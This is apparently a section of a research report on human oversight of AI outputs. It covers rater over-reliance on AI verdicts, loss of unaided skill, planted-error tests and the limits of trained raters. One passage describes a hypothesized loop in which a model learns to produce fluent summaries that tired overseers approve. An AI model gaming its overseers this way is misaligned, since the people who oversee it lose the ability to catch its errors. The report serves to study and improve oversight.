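Quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters who saw them did significantly worse than raters with no help. A bonus for accuracy did not prevent this over-reliance.

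In a later round, majority verdicts from raters who had quotations were right on 84.5 per cent of the uncertain sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3 per cent. Earlier participants could take part again, so practice may explain some of this gain.

By the final round, unassisted raters were right on 82.7 per cent of all sentences and 74.1 per cent of the uncertain ones. Quotations no longer helped raters significantly, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0 per cent. An organisation that tests an assistant on new raters should therefore test it again once those raters have more experience.

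Unassisted raters gained about seven points on the uncertain sentences as well as on the whole set, so the skills that raters develop on ordinary items may help with harder ones. But the rounds did not all have the same participants, and some people may have seen the sentences before. Even the uncertain sentences had answers that trained fact-checkers could find.

Shi and colleagues found that offering alternatives did not reliably prevent over-reliance. Their assistant showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time on one dataset and 16 per cent on another. In an observational comparison, raters recognised 81.2 per cent of unsafe agent plans with this help and 89.7 per cent without it.

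### What raters can do without the assistant

If raters rely on an assistant, their accuracy may fall when it is unavailable. Jain and colleagues did not retest their raters after removing the assistant. The closest evidence comes from a four-week study of people judging whether information was true, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025). In each session, participants judged items alone, then with a persuasive AI, then alone again. The AI made them much more accurate while they could use it, but their accuracy on the unaided items that followed fell from week to week.

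The participants' accuracy at the start of each session did not fall in the same way, so they seem to have partly recovered between sessions, which makes a permanent loss of skill less likely. After the assisted items, they may have been tired or less willing to check things themselves. In either case, they gained no lasting ability to judge alone, so their improvement depended on the assistant. They were not professional raters, and the result may not apply to people who receive training.

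Teaching people a method may work better than giving them verdicts. *Althea* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, cites research on lateral reading, which means looking up what other sources say about a claim or its source. People who were explicitly taught the method were more likely to use it and became more accurate, though they still relied on some weak signs of credibility.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI can wear down the attention and skill that oversight needs. They hypothesize a feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves fluent summaries, training treats the approvals as success, and the model produces more summaries that are easy to approve. Much of their evidence comes from people using other kinds of automation. They answer the possible objection that people will adapt, as they did with search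 engines, by arguing that following an agent through many steps is much more demanding than judging a search result.

They recommend having people record their own view before they see the AI's, and regularly work without it. An organisation could also test for dependence by withholding the assistant on a random share of test items. If raters' unaided accuracy falls over several months while their assisted accuracy holds steady, they are probably becoming dependent. The test also needs enough items on which the assistant is wrong. If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, 100 randomly chosen items will include only about ten that it gets wrong.

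### Making test items more like the hard work

The most direct remedy is to have experts spot-check a random sample of ordinary work. This includes hard outputs in their true proportion, but it is expensive. If experts need two hours per output at 60 dollars an hour, checking 100 outputs will cost 12,000 dollars. Only about 20 will come from the hard fifth, so an estimate of 70 per cent accuracy on hard outputs will have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The organisation can sample more heavily from outputs on which raters disagree, as long as it adjusts for this when estimating overall accuracy.

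Experts will also be unable to settle some outputs. Dropping these would bring back the original bias, so it is better to report a range. If experts settle 90 of 100 outputs and the rater was right on 80 of those, the rater's accuracy on the full sample is between 80 and 90 per cent.

When this process reveals an error that raters missed, the organisation can plant errors of the same kind in new outputs. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors, and suggest that a rater who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Basing planted errors on recent misses keeps the tests closer to what the current model gets wrong. However, the organisation can only plant kinds of error that somebody has already discovered, so the tests will always lag behind the model. If raters and experts both miss a kind of error, the tests will never include it.

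Another option is to test raters on hard items outside their own field, where experts know the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes this as a way to study oversight. A rater untrained in chemistry who judges a difficult chemical argument is in a similar position to a chemist who judges one that no chemist fully understands. The paper also suggests using completed research projects whose results are too recent to be in the model's training data.

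The comparison is imperfect because the first rater could find the missing knowledge in textbooks, while the chemist may need an idea that nobody has yet explained. Good items are also hard to find. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks and used eight datasets, and many of the others were too easy for current models or lacked reliable reference answers.

### How far to trust better-trained raters

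There is a reasonable case that well-trained raters remain a sound basis for oversight. The raters that Jain and colleagues studied were more accurate than the AI where the AI's confidence was low, and later groups of raters were more accurate still. Shi and colleagues found that on 12.7 per cent of all items, the majority of unassisted raters was right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Human and model errors were also less correlated (0.41) than the errors of two different models (0.60). People can therefore catch some errors that a second AI would miss.

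Better raters should also improve the model's training. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, if the raters' own training had raised their catch rate for subtle errors from 30 to 60 per cent, the model would have made about five or six errors after two rounds instead of 15.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues, by contrast, that careful selection and training of judges will probably not be enough because human judgement is fundamentally limited. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones may help, but experts can disagree about those too. The paper gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. They changed their minds only after experiments and a new theory, and safety researchers may not get a similar chance to correct a mistake.

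Results from Shi and colleagues also give this view some support. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, AI confidence measures and sources of human answers. Even when they picked the best method for each combination after seeing the results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the human or AI answers alone. People had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but the methods could not reliably detect when to use it.

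Training is most likely to help when a careful person could find the error with more time or better evidence, as with many of Gemini's false sentences. Trusting raters on questions that nobody can settle is much harder to justify, however well they score on test items. An organisation can get some idea of the risk by grouping test items by how long experts took to settle them. If a rater's score falls from 95 per cent on ten-minute items to 85 per cent on hour-long items and 70 per cent on day-long items, the organisation has little reason to expect high accuracy on items that experts could not settle at all.
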